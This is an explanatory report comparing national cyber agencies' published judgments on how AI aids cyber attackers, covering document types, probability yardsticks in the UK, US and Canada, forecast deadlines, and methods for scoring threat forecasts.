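# Government judgments on how AI helps cyber attackers, compared and scored

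## Which agencies judge how AI helps attackers, and in what documents?

National cyber security agencies publish judgments on how much artificial intelligence (AI) helps people who break into computer systems, which of those people gain most, and how soon. Ministers use these judgments to set policy, and companies use them to decide how much to spend on defence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published an assessment devoted to the subject in January 2024. By the end of 2026, agencies in Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the United States, continental Europe and Singapore had also written about it, though often without making a forecast. Some of their documents give forecasts with a probability and a time period. Others report the number of incidents in the previous year or list urgent fixes for system owners.

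### Attack chains, software flaws and uplift

An intrusion usually takes several steps, which analysts call an attack chain. The attacker first researches the target to find ways in (reconnaissance), then deceives a person or exploits a software flaw. Deceiving people into giving access or information is called social engineering. Its most familiar form is phishing, in which a message lures someone into typing a password or opening a malicious file. Once inside, the attacker moves from machine to machine towards something valuable (lateral movement), then copies data out (exfiltration) or does damage. Ransomware gangs often do both, stealing files and encrypting the originals, and then demand money.

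The software route depends on a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a system, and an exploit, which is the code that takes advantage of it. A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as no fix exists. Once the vendor issues a fix, it becomes a known vulnerability, and attackers must find systems whose owners have not installed the update. For a hospital that installs updates once a quarter, the flaw stays just as dangerous until the next update. Attackers benefit from skill at discovering flaws when they use zero-days and from speed when they use known vulnerabilities. AI might help with one much more than the other, so the agencies usually judge them separately.

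Uplift is the extra capability an attacker gains from using AI. The fullest public attempt to grade it is a table in the NCSC's January 2024 assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The table covers three groups of attackers, from highly capable states down to novices, and five activities: reconnaissance, social engineering (including phishing and passwords), tools such as malware and exploits, lateral movement, and exfiltration. The grades, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift". This scale is easy to misread because plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift".

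Uplift measures how much an attacker improves, so a novice can gain more than a state from the same tool and still be the weaker attacker. For phishing, the NCSC rated the effect of AI as "significant uplift (from low base)" for novices and only "uplift" for the most capable states.

### Four kinds of official statement

A threat assessment tells decision-makers who might attack, how, and how likely an attack is, early enough for them to prepare. On its page about *national cyber threat assessments*, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes its series as forward-looking and says it explains the threats, gives their likelihood and outlines how they will evolve. The Cyber Centre, as it is usually called, is part of the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's signals intelligence agency. Agencies also publish material about threats that isn't an assessment in this sense, but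 news coverage tends to treat it all alike.

A **formal assessment** commits an agency to a forecast more clearly than any other kind of document. The agency sets its main conclusions apart as key judgements, states the period they cover, and uses a probability word with a published definition in most of them. The NCSC issued eight key judgements in January 2024 for the following two years. It issued six more in May 2025, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, and published a third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, in November 2026, with projections to 2028.

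Agencies sometimes state their judgments on AI outside the highlighted list. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* also has six key judgements, which cover state adversaries, the market in criminal services and ransomware, but its judgment on AI is elsewhere in the text. Two years later, the Cyber Centre repeated in an advisory that AI technologies are "almost certainly" lowering the barriers to entry and improving the quality, scale and precision of malicious activity.

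An **annual threat report** mostly looks back. The Australian Signals Directorate says its *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26* is meant to raise public and industry awareness of emerging threats, but much of it counts what the agency did that year. *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency notified organisations of possible malicious activity more than 4,400 times in the year to June, an increase of almost 80%. A single alert in May about flaws in the web hosting software cPanel went to 340 organisations and led to more than 60 confirmed incidents. These counts are useful for testing forecasts later, but they are not forecasts themselves, and a rise in notifications may reflect more activity by the agency as much as by attackers.

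Annual reports sometimes contain predictions. The NCSC's Annual Review 2026 covers September 2025 to August 2026. Its chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, opens with a summary predicting that AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. The summary gives no date for this.

An agency issues an **advisory or bulletin** when something has happened, and most of the text is advice. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin* (2026) came out in late October, in the same week as public reports that a group known as Storm-0940 had used an agentic framework (software that lets an AI model plan and run tools through many steps) against hundreds of organisations. The Cyber Centre told readers to require stronger log-in checks, patch internet-facing systems and keep offline backups. The bulletin also forecasts that as the tools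 get better, AI-enabled attacks "will likely" be aimed more narrowly, and defenders will find them harder to spot. The Cyber Centre commits itself to this forecast with the words "we assess", but it sets no deadline, so the forecast can never be scored as having failed.

A month later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), which it calls an advisory. The advisory deals almost entirely with the present. For example, it gives each main AI attack tool's share of the servers that the Cyber Centre could find running such tools worldwide (about 46% ran one called ARTEX). It refers readers to the 2024 assessment for the general judgment.

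**Speeches, blog posts and press releases** are meant to persuade, and they commit the agency least. In December 2026 Peter Haigh signed a blog post, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, whose title combines a claim about the present with a demand. New Zealand's agency, also called the National Cyber Security Centre, published a short article in its quarterly series, NCSC NZ's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*. The article uses no probability words. Its closest thing to a forecast is that the newest models "look set to change the threat landscape" considerably, and its main example is an announcement by the AI company Anthropic about its own model. Joint statements also belong in this group. On 23 June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia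 and New Zealand, signed a call for organisations to prepare, which New Zealand published as NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*.

A speech may also relay a judgment that analysts made elsewhere, and the wording tends to become less accurate as it is repeated. In June 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke about attacks on old technology. According to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, the NCSC judged that by 2028 attackers "will likely" use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in that technology at scale. The summary line of Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* drops "likely" and states that hackers "will" do so.

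News reports can also understate an agency's confidence. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that AI tools would "almost certainly" improve attackers' ability to exploit known vulnerabilities by 2027, but Tech Monitor reported that they "will likely" do so, a much weaker judgment.

The most widely reported warning of 2026 shows a third sort of drift. The headline of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, describes the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) uses "must expect" in its headline and "should be prepared for" in its summary. It is sensible to prepare for an event with a one in ten chance, but few people would say a country was facing it. The assessment is therefore a better basis than the headlines for holding the NCSC to its word.

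### The main documents, with dates

The agencies outside the UK and Canada mostly publish annual reports. New Zealand's latest is NCSC NZ's *Cyber Threat Report 2026*, which Reuters covered on 24 September (Craymer, 2026, *New Zealand says China is its most persistent state-backed cyber threat*). The EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, publishes a yearly *Threat Landscape*. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) reports on the state of IT security in the country, France's ANSSI publishes a *Panorama de la cybermenace*, and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) publishes the *Singapore Cyber Landscape*. The last four agencies rely mainly on incidents from the period just past.

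The two American documents assess future dangers of every sort, from drug trafficking to war. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) writes the *Annual Threat Assessment* on behalf of all the US intelligence agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) writes the *Homeland Threat Assessment*. Each has only a few sentences on AI-assisted intrusion, so they offer much less to score than a British assessment on that subject alone. Canada also publishes assessments of a single kind of crime. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security announced the latest in *Cyber Centre releases Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025 to 2027* (2026).

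The rows for ODNI, DHS, ENISA, BSI, ANSSI and CSA list editions from 2024 and 2025, which newer ones may have replaced. A dash marks a missing date.

| Publisher | Document | Type | Published | Information cut-off | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, UK | The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat | Formal assessment | 24 January 2024 | None stated | Next two years |
| NCSC, UK | Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027 | Formal assessment | 7 May 2025 | None stated | To 2027 |
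| NCSC, UK | Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion | Formal assessment | November 2026 | – | To 2028 |
| NCSC, UK | Annual Review 2026 | Annual report | Late 2026 | – | September 2025 to August 2026 |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026 | Formal assessment | 30 October 2024 | 20 September 2024 | To 2026 |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Ransomware Threat Outlook | Formal assessment, one topic | 28 January 2026 | – | 2025 to 2027 |
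| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Bulletin on agentic AI | Bulletin | 25 October 2026 | – | Current events |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Advisory on AI-enabled tools | Advisory | 21 November 2026 | – | Current events |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26 | Annual report | 26 October 2026 | – | Year to June 2026 |
| NCSC NZ | Cyber Threat Report 2026 | Annual report | September 2026 | – | – |
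| ODNI, US | Annual Threat Assessment 2025 | Formal assessment, all threats | 25 March 2025 | 18 March 2025 | Mainly the year ahead |
| DHS, US | Homeland Threat Assessment 2025 | Formal assessment, all threats | October 2024 | – | 2025 |
| ENISA, EU | Threat Landscape 2025 | Annual report | October 2025 | – | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| BSI, Germany | The State of IT Security in Germany 2025 | Annual report | November 2025 | – | July 2024 to June 2025 |
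| ANSSI, France | Panorama de la cybermenace 2024 | Annual report | March 2025 | – | 2024 |
| CSA, Singapore | Singapore Cyber Landscape 2024/2025 | Annual report | September 2025 | – | Mainly 2024 |

The cut-off column matters because the date an agency stopped taking in information lets a reader tell which events its analysts foresaw and which they already knew about. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) printed its cut-off date, which was 40 days before it released the assessment. The NCSC printed no such date in 2024 or 2025. The Cyber Centre publishes a new edition every two years, and in late November 2026, with the period of the 2024 edition almost over, it was still citing that edition's judgments.

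### How analysts make an assessment

The Cyber Centre gives the clearest public account of how an agency reaches these judgments. Its analysts draw on classified and unclassified reporting, what the Communications Security Establishment sees while defending the Canadian government's networks, and what it learns from spying abroad. They evaluate the quality of this information, explore alternative explanations, try to correct for bias, and express their conclusions in probabilistic language. They write "we assess" or "we judge" to mark an inference.

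The NCSC lists similar sources: classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, with expert input from government, companies and foreign partners. Its assessment team belongs to a cross-government profession of intelligence analysts that sets common standards. In the US, a directive called ICD 203 sets the standards for analysts and requires them to explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from assumption.

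The public reports may be shortened versions of longer assessments. When the British minister Pat McFadden presented the May 2025 report at the NCSC's annual conference, he said "we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", according to Tech Monitor. Outsiders cannot see what the NCSC took out. The Cyber Centre promises readers as much justification as it can give while protecting its sources, so they can check its conclusions against later events but often cannot check its reasoning. The British and Canadian accounts also don't explain who reviews a draft or what happens when an analyst disagrees with it. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia Warns of 'Unprecedented' AI Threat* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate used some AI tools to compile its latest annual report.

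### What the assessments leave out and take for granted

The NCSC's first two assessments, from 2024 and 2025, differ in scope. The 2024 assessment left out threats to AI tools themselves and the risks of building AI into other systems. The 2025 assessment included both, and one of its six key judgements is that the spread of AI through the UK's infrastructure gives attackers more targets. It explicitly excluded influence operations, such as propaganda campaigns that use AI-generated text or video. Canada's national assessment, in its first key judgement, treats network attacks and online information campaigns as two parts of one state activity. British and Canadian statements about "the threat" may therefore cover different things.

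In its 2024 judgments, the NCSC assumed "no significant breakthrough in transformative AI" during the two years. It defined transformative AI as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, such as artificial general intelligence. It said the assumption needed regular review because a breakthrough could change the outlook for malware and for zero-day exploits in particular. Stating the assumption was honest, but it makes the judgments harder to score. If a judgment on zero-days failed, the NCSC could reply that a breakthrough had occurred, and it gave no test for what would count as one.

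By May 2025 the NCSC had dropped the assumption. It wrote instead that AI and its use in cyber operations were changing fast and that "technical surprise is likely". One key judgement, on critical systems becoming more vulnerable by 2027, had a different condition attached and holds only if defences lag or stay as they are.

In 2024 the NCSC expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the attackers' gains, but said it did not yet know how much. A forecast that AI will help attackers therefore does not necessarily imply more harm to victims, and an agency can be right about the help but wrong about the harm.

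### Why testing bodies supply evidence and not assessments

Another UK public body, the AI Security Institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests what AI models can do. Its cyber attack tasks include breaking into a cyber range, a simulated network built for the purpose. The results show how far a given model gets, with given tools and a given budget, against a network whose makers know every flaw in it.

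Judging a threat takes more than testing models. The NCSC described each group of attackers by intent and existing capability before it graded any uplift in its 2024 table, and no test of a model can measure either. Whether a criminal gang will use a model to attack a water company next year depends on the gang's skills and aims, whether it can get the model and bypass its safeguards, and how well the company has patched its systems. Finding that out requires intelligence collection and reports from victims, which the NCSC and its counterparts abroad handle. The institute's tests can show their analysts that an attack has become technically possible, sometimes well before anyone has tried it on a real target.

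## What do the agencies' probability words and time limits mean?

In British, American and Canadian threat assessments, "likely" stands for a range of percentages that differs by country. British analysts call the table that matches such words to percentages a probability yardstick. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the current version. It is named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for intelligence analysts across government. Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's analysts, developed the original in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story. The NCSC says it uses the yardstick for every assessment, judgement or prediction it makes.

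The American table is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), which applies to all US intelligence agencies. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security prints its own chart in the national assessment of October 2024.

### Three scales side by side

| UK (PHIA yardstick) | US (Directive 203) | Canada (Cyber Centre) |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Almost no chance: 1–9% |
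| Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 10–24% |
| Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–39% |
| Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Roughly even chance: 40–59% |
| Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 60–74% |
| Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 75–89% |
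| Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certainly: 90–99% |

The same probability can have different labels on the American, Canadian and British scales. A 92% chance is "very likely" on the American scale and "almost certainly" on the Canadian one. On the British scale it falls between two terms, because "highly likely" stops at about 90% and "almost certain" starts at about 95%. The scales differ even more at 42%, which is "unlikely" on the American scale, a "roughly even chance" on the Canadian one and a "realistic possibility" on the British one.

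The bottom row matters most for judgments about AI because the agencies use its wording so often. Five of the six key judgements that the NCSC published in May 2025 contain the words "almost certainly". If agencies keep to their scales, such forecasts should fail at most about one time in twenty for a British agency and one time in ten for a Canadian one. Anyone scoring the forecasts, for example with the Brier score (the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened), first has to pick a number inside the range.

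The British scale has six gaps of about five points each, so it has no word for nearly a third of percentages. An analyst who believes the chance is 52% must round up to "likely" or down to "realistic possibility". The UK government marks the limits as approximate and doesn't explain the gaps. The gaps do keep neighbouring words from overlapping, whereas on the American scale an 80% chance is both "likely" and "very likely".

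None of these percentages comes from counting similar cases. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security writes that its figures are "not derived via statistical analysis" and are based on logic, available information and earlier judgments. The British government says it uses probability words because most intelligence judgments lack quantitative data and a figure such as 55% would look too precise.

Agencies also use probability words that are missing from their own scales, or make forecasts without giving a probability. The Cyber Centre lists "possibly" among its probability qualifiers, but its chart has no band for it. Two of the eight key judgements that the NCSC issued in January 2024 have no yardstick term. One describes the present, saying that all types of attacker were already using AI. The other forecasts that the threat to 2025 would come from improvements to existing techniques. Under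 PHIA's common standards, analysts may use other probability wording but should explain what it means.

Sometimes an agency uses a word from its probability scale but leaves unclear what the word applies to. A key judgement in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025 to 2027* (2025) is that all organisations "almost certainly risk being targeted" at some point. The Cyber Centre is at least 90% sure that a risk exists, but nearly every organisation faces some risk, and the judgement leaves its size open. In the NCSC's May 2025 assessment, one key judgement is that there will "almost certainly" be a divide between well-defended and vulnerable systems, "making" cyber security at scale more important. "Almost certainly" could be read as covering both claims, but the body of the assessment describes AI as only "likely" to make cyber security at scale more important.

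### What "realistic possibility" means

On the British yardstick, a "realistic possibility" is a chance of about 40% to just under 50%, so analysts who use the term think the event is slightly more likely not to happen. In ordinary English the phrase could mean any chance from 5% upwards. In both 2024 and 2025 the NCSC introduced the yardstick under the heading "How likely is a 'realistic possibility'?", so it seems to know that readers find the term difficult.

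The NCSC uses "realistic possibility" in several of its most important judgments on AI. In 2024 it saw a realistic possibility that AI would improve the malware and exploits of the most capable states, and that some of these states already had enough malware to train a model to evade security filters. Readers who take the phrase to mean "we can't rule it out" will think the agency was much less worried than it was. If they take it as a prediction, they will call the agency wrong when nothing happens, even though the forecast treated that outcome as slightly more likely.

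American analysts had the same problem with a very similar phrase. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a founder of US intelligence analysis, describes a 1951 estimate that called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant about a 65% chance, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

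### Forecasts without a yardstick

The three scales do not cover ENISA, Germany's BSI, France's ANSSI, the Australian Signals Directorate or Singapore's CSA. These agencies need probability words for forecasts, but not for counts of past incidents. If one of them writes that AI is "likely" to help attackers, the word corresponds to a percentage only if the same report includes a scale. "May" and "could" usually have no assigned percentage, even where a scale exists.

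By contrast, New Zealand's NCSC NZ uses an unqualified "will". Its article on the newest AI models says that malicious actors "will also be able to use" the flaws that such models find, faster and on a larger scale than before. It's hard to tell whether "will" means near certainty here or is just the ordinary future tense.

British press releases also drop the yardstick words. In January 2024 the NCSC judged in its assessment that criminals' use of AI would "likely" contribute to the global ransomware threat, but wrote in its press release that the threat was "expected" to rise. In its May 2025 press release, it replaced the "almost certainly" of its judgment on known vulnerabilities with "set to". Neither phrase is on the yardstick, so "expected" could mean 55% or 95%.

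News reports can change the probability an agency gave by changing its wording. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's "highly likely" for its November 2026 judgment on AI-powered malware, but the headline of Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, uses "likely". On the British yardstick, that lowers the forecast from 80–90% to 55–75%.

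A forecast without a defined probability is difficult to prove wrong. If an agency writes that AI "could" enable attacks on hospitals, it is right whether or not the attacks happen. Two agencies that both write "could" may also disagree widely about how likely the attacks are without either agency, or anyone else, noticing.

### How readers understand the words

A probability yardstick helps only if readers understand the words as the analysts meant them. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s, and the results are discouraging for agencies that print the table once and use only the words after that.

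Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms*, showed people pairs of spinners whose coloured areas displayed different probabilities. The participants judged how much better a word such as "doubtful" or "likely" described one spinner than the other. The researchers used these comparisons to work out how well each word fitted every probability from 0 to 1 for each person. People differed greatly, but each person's meanings were stable, so carelessness doesn't fully explain why readers disagree about "likely".

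In a later experiment, reported in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers statements from the panel's reports. The volunteers read the probability words as closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they took "very likely" to mean a lower probability. Their answers also varied with their politics and views on climate change. When the researchers printed a numerical range beside each word, the answers moved closer to the official meanings, whatever the reader's politics. Budescu and colleagues (2014) repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern.

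Readers are more likely to interpret a probability word as the agencies intend when the percentages appear in brackets right after it. *Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the American intelligence scale on 924 people online. Some saw the percentages in brackets after each word, some could open the full table in a new window, and some could see the range by moving the mouse over the word. A control group got no percentages. On average, 32% of the control group's answers fitted the official range, compared with 66% when the numbers were in brackets. The separate table and the mouse-over text brought no substantial improvement.

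The NCSC and the Cyber Centre both set out their scales near the front of an assessment, then use the words without the numbers. This is closer to the format that failed in the experiments than to the one that worked. Most participants in the experiments were members of the public, so the results may not apply to officials who read intelligence every week and may learn the scale by heart. But the NCSC also addresses its AI assessments to small businesses and sole traders, who can't reasonably be expected to learn it.

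Some researchers want to drop the words. *Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) compared words, numbers and the two together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers did better than words, and adding words to the numbers didn't help. *Words or Numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2021) argues that intelligence agencies should switch to numbers because words are inherently vague, while training can fix most of the problems with numbers. The British government defines "realistic possibility" as almost exactly 40 to 50%, so giving that range would be no more precise than using the phrase, though the government's worry about false precision is reasonable.

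The US Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main report series in 1976 and later ended the experiment. Since then, reformers have mostly tried to improve the probability words. One way is to set each word's range to match what readers already take it to mean. Scales made this way have worked better than official ones, both for climate reports and among intelligence analysts. A former US analyst writing in The Cipher Brief proposes replacing the directive's seven bands with four, arguing that analysts would find them easier to use and use them more often. But fewer bands would give less detail, and a reader deciding how much to spend on defence may need to know whether "likely" means 60% or 85%.

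### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Analytic confidence describes how good the evidence behind a judgment is, not how probable the event is. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence. Someone guessing whether a foreign state has a secret store of malware may also say about 50%, but only because they have so little evidence. One new report could move the malware estimate to 10% or 90%, while hardly anything would change the estimate for the coin.

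The UK government rates analysts' confidence in a judgment as high, moderate or low. Analysts base the rating on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

The NCSC gave no confidence ratings in its January 2024 or May 2025 assessment, although it belongs to the profession that uses them. It may have removed them before publication. Readers can guess that AI would score badly on changeability, especially as the NCSC warned in 2025 that it expected technical surprises. But they can't tell which of the six judgements rest on intercepted messages or seized tools and which rest on general reasoning about where the technology is going. The Canadian national assessment also gives no confidence ratings. Its account of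 methods mentions evaluating the quality of information, but its scale covers only likelihood.

American analysts must indicate both likelihood and confidence for major judgments. The ODNI directive also bars them from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix the two up. The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, which proved badly wrong, gave confidence levels without explaining them. A 2007 version of the directive made confidence statements compulsory but did not define the levels, so agencies applied them differently and senior readers complained of confusion.

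Critics within the US intelligence agencies doubt that anyone can fully separate probability from confidence. Poor sources should lower an analyst's confidence, but they should also stop the analyst from calling an event almost certain, so "almost certainly, with low confidence" makes little sense. The critics also note that analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default, and readers learn little from a rating that is nearly always the same. Still, even a crude confidence rating would be useful for a term like "realistic possibility", because thin evidence and a truly balanced question are hardest to tell apart when the probability is near the middle of the scale.

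### When does a forecast run out?

The ODNI directive asks analysts to address timing as well as likelihood, so that others can later check whether the judgments were right. British and Canadian analysts usually give a time period, but the same document may use several phrases for it. The table shows when the period could end under each phrase.

| Phrase | Published | Earliest end | Latest end |
|---|---|---|---|
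| "before 2025" (NCSC) | 24 January 2024 | End of 2024 | End of 2024 |
| "to 2025" (NCSC) | 24 January 2024 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
| "over the next eighteen months" (NCSC) | 24 January 2024 | July 2025 | July 2025 |
| "over the next two years" (NCSC) | 24 January 2024 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| "by 2027", "to 2027" (NCSC) | 7 May 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
| "in the next 2 years" (Cyber Centre, ransomware) | 28 January 2026 | September 2027 | January 2028 |
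| "to 2028" (NCSC) | November 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
| "near term", "to 2027 and beyond" (NCSC) | 2024 and 2025 | Not stated | Not stated |

"By 2027" is the most troublesome of these. Strictly, it means before 2027 begins, about 20 months after the NCSC published the assessment. But many people would also accept an event in autumn 2027, and that year ends about 32 months after publication. In early December 2026, the strict deadline is less than four weeks away and the looser one is more than a year away. "To 2027" has the same two readings, and the NCSC defines neither phrase.

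The NCSC's press releases suggest the generous reading. In May 2025 the agency rephrased "to 2027" as "over the next two years", which ends in May 2027. Its November 2026 assessment makes projections "to 2028", and a press release that month placed AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure "within two years", or by November 2028. Both dates fall within the named year, so the press office at least seems to include that year. But press officers don't set the terms of an assessment, and both dates fall before the end of the year.

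The generous reading helps the NCSC when it predicts that something will happen, because the extra months give the event more time to occur. But in May 2025 the NCSC also judged the development of advanced attacks that are fully automated from start to finish "unlikely to 2027", and extra months make that forecast more likely to be wrong. A scorer who chose the reading separately for each judgment could make the agency look good or bad at will.

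Canada's Cyber Centre based its ransomware outlook on information up to 4 September 2025 but released it almost five months later, so "the next 2 years" could start on either date. Counting from the cut-off is fairer to readers who want to know how far ahead the analysts could see, and it fits the 2027 end date in the title.

"Near term" has no fixed length. The NCSC's 2024 assessment uses the phrase in its title and covers two years, so two years is a fair guess there. Officials can be vaguer still when they speak in public. Martin reports that Richard Horne of the NCSC warned in November 2026 of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the "coming months". The Five Eyes agencies had written in June that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Neither statement gives a number of months, so a critic would struggle to name the date on which either one failed.

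### Converting a probability to another period

Forecasts that cover different periods can be compared by converting each to a yearly probability. If an agency calls an event "unlikely" over two years, it might mean 30%, the middle of the British range. If the yearly risk is constant at p, the chance that the event happens in neither year is (1 − p)², which must equal 70%. The yearly risk is therefore 1 − √0.7, or about 16%, slightly more than half of 30%. For a probability P over T years, the general formula is p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

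A 30% chance each year becomes a 51% chance over two years, because the chance of the event not happening in either year is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If an American assessment for the year ahead and a British one for the next two years both call the same event "unlikely", and both mean 30%, the Americans are forecasting a considerably higher risk.

Assuming a constant yearly risk works best for events whose causes stay much the same, such as floods on an unaltered river. It is a weak assumption here because AI models are becoming more capable and attackers need time to learn how to use them, so the risk is probably higher in the second year than in the first. If the risk doubles, the same 30% over two years splits into about 11% in the first year and, if nothing has happened by then, about 22% in the second. With a constant risk, both figures would be about 16%. A quiet first year is therefore weaker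 evidence that the agency was wrong if the risk is rising.

The ambiguity of "to 2027" can change which probability word fits a given assessment of the threat. By the same arithmetic, a 30% chance over 20 months becomes about 43% over 32 months if the risk is constant, and more if it is growing. On the British scale, that moves the event from "unlikely" to a "realistic possibility".

This method works only for events that either happen or don't, such as the first fully automated attack of a certain kind. Many of the agencies' judgments describe trends, for example that AI will increase the volume of attacks. A trend has no yearly chance of occurring, so its probability can't meaningfully be divided among the years. To test a judgment about volume, a scorer needs a way to measure volume and a starting level for comparison.

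## How can a threat judgment be scored?

To score a threat judgment, someone must turn it into a yes-or-no question with a deadline, decide what probability the agency gave to "yes", and, after the deadline, measure how far that probability was from the outcome. The arithmetic is easy, but writing the question is hard, and careless wording can make the same judgment score well or badly.

### From a sentence to a question

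The scorer first copies the agency's sentence exactly, with its date, and counts it once even if it appears several times. The NCSC's May 2025 assessment repeats all six key judgements in its body, almost word for word, so counting both versions would double their weight. The body also contains forecasts that are not among the key judgements, including one on fully automated attacks.

Each kind of statement needs different evidence, so the scorer then has to classify the sentence.

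| Kind of judgment | Example from the NCSC, May 2025 | What the scorer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Statement about the present | Attackers are "almost certainly already using AI" to improve existing methods | Later evidence about May 2025 |
| Direction of change | AI will "highly likely" increase the volume and impact of intrusions | A measure and a starting level |
| Size of change | "A large proportion" of systems will be more vulnerable | A number |
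| Discrete event | Fully automated advanced attacks are "unlikely to 2027" | A definition of the event |
| Conditional | If defences lag or don't change, there is a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable | Proof that the condition held |

An agency deserves little credit for correctly judging the direction of a change. Hardly anyone in 2025 expected AI to make attackers less effective, so it was safe to write that AI would "almost certainly" make them more effective. A judgment about the size of the change would be much more informative, but "a large proportion" of systems could mean 30% or 80%. A conditional judgment can't be scored if its condition isn't met. For example, if the operators of critical systems greatly improved their defences after May 2025, the forecast about those systems was neither right nor wrong.

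Next, the scorer converts the probability word to a number. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, suggest using the middle of the word's official range unless the analysts have recorded something more exact. On the British yardstick, "unlikely" becomes 30% and "likely" becomes 65%.

Some forecasts have no official probability range. For these, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, had several people read the text and estimate the probability it implied, then averaged their answers. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used the same approach on 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports. But Mandel points out in a commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction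 market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, that the readers' estimates were strongly correlated with their own forecasts, so they may have been reading their opinions into the reports. An official range avoids that problem, even if it is wide.

The scorer also needs a resolution rule, a written test for whether the forecast came true. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of an analyst who writes that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, will likely lose power "soon". If Assad goes into exile two years later, reasonable people could disagree about whether the analyst was right. Replacing "soon" with "by 31 December 2015" would settle the matter.

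For a cyber attack, the rule also has to specify what counts as the event, whose reports count as proof and how large a part AI must have played. Ideally the scorer writes the rule before looking at any evidence, because people who know what happened tend to pick a definition that fits it. Anyone writing a rule in December 2026 for a 2025 forecast already knows something about what happened. A partial remedy is to write both a strict rule and a lenient one and see whether the verdict changes.

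If a deadline such as "to 2027" can be read in two ways, the scorer should use one reading for every forecast or show the results for both. The scorer also has to keep looking for evidence after the deadline, because victims may take months to discover an intrusion or admit to it.

How to check whether a predicted event happened depends on the subject. In the *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025), Manger and van der Weide describe how they checked predictions by trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces. Two researchers separately looked up each predicted event in a news database. Their results differed for only five forecasts, all because of data-entry mistakes. This method works for events that newspapers cover. But many intrusions never become public, so finding no report of a secret attack by a foreign state is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

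The scorer can then give one of four verdicts: the event came true, it did not, the question is still open, or nobody can determine the answer. If an agency called an event "unlikely" and it happened, the verdict is "came true", even though that counts against the agency.

Scoring forecasts before the deadline can distort the results. A scorer can record an attack as soon as it happens, but cannot record that no attack happened until the forecast period ends. Until then, only attacks that have happened can be scored, and each one counts for the agencies that called it likely and against those that called it unlikely. An early scorecard therefore overrates bold agencies and underrates cautious ones.

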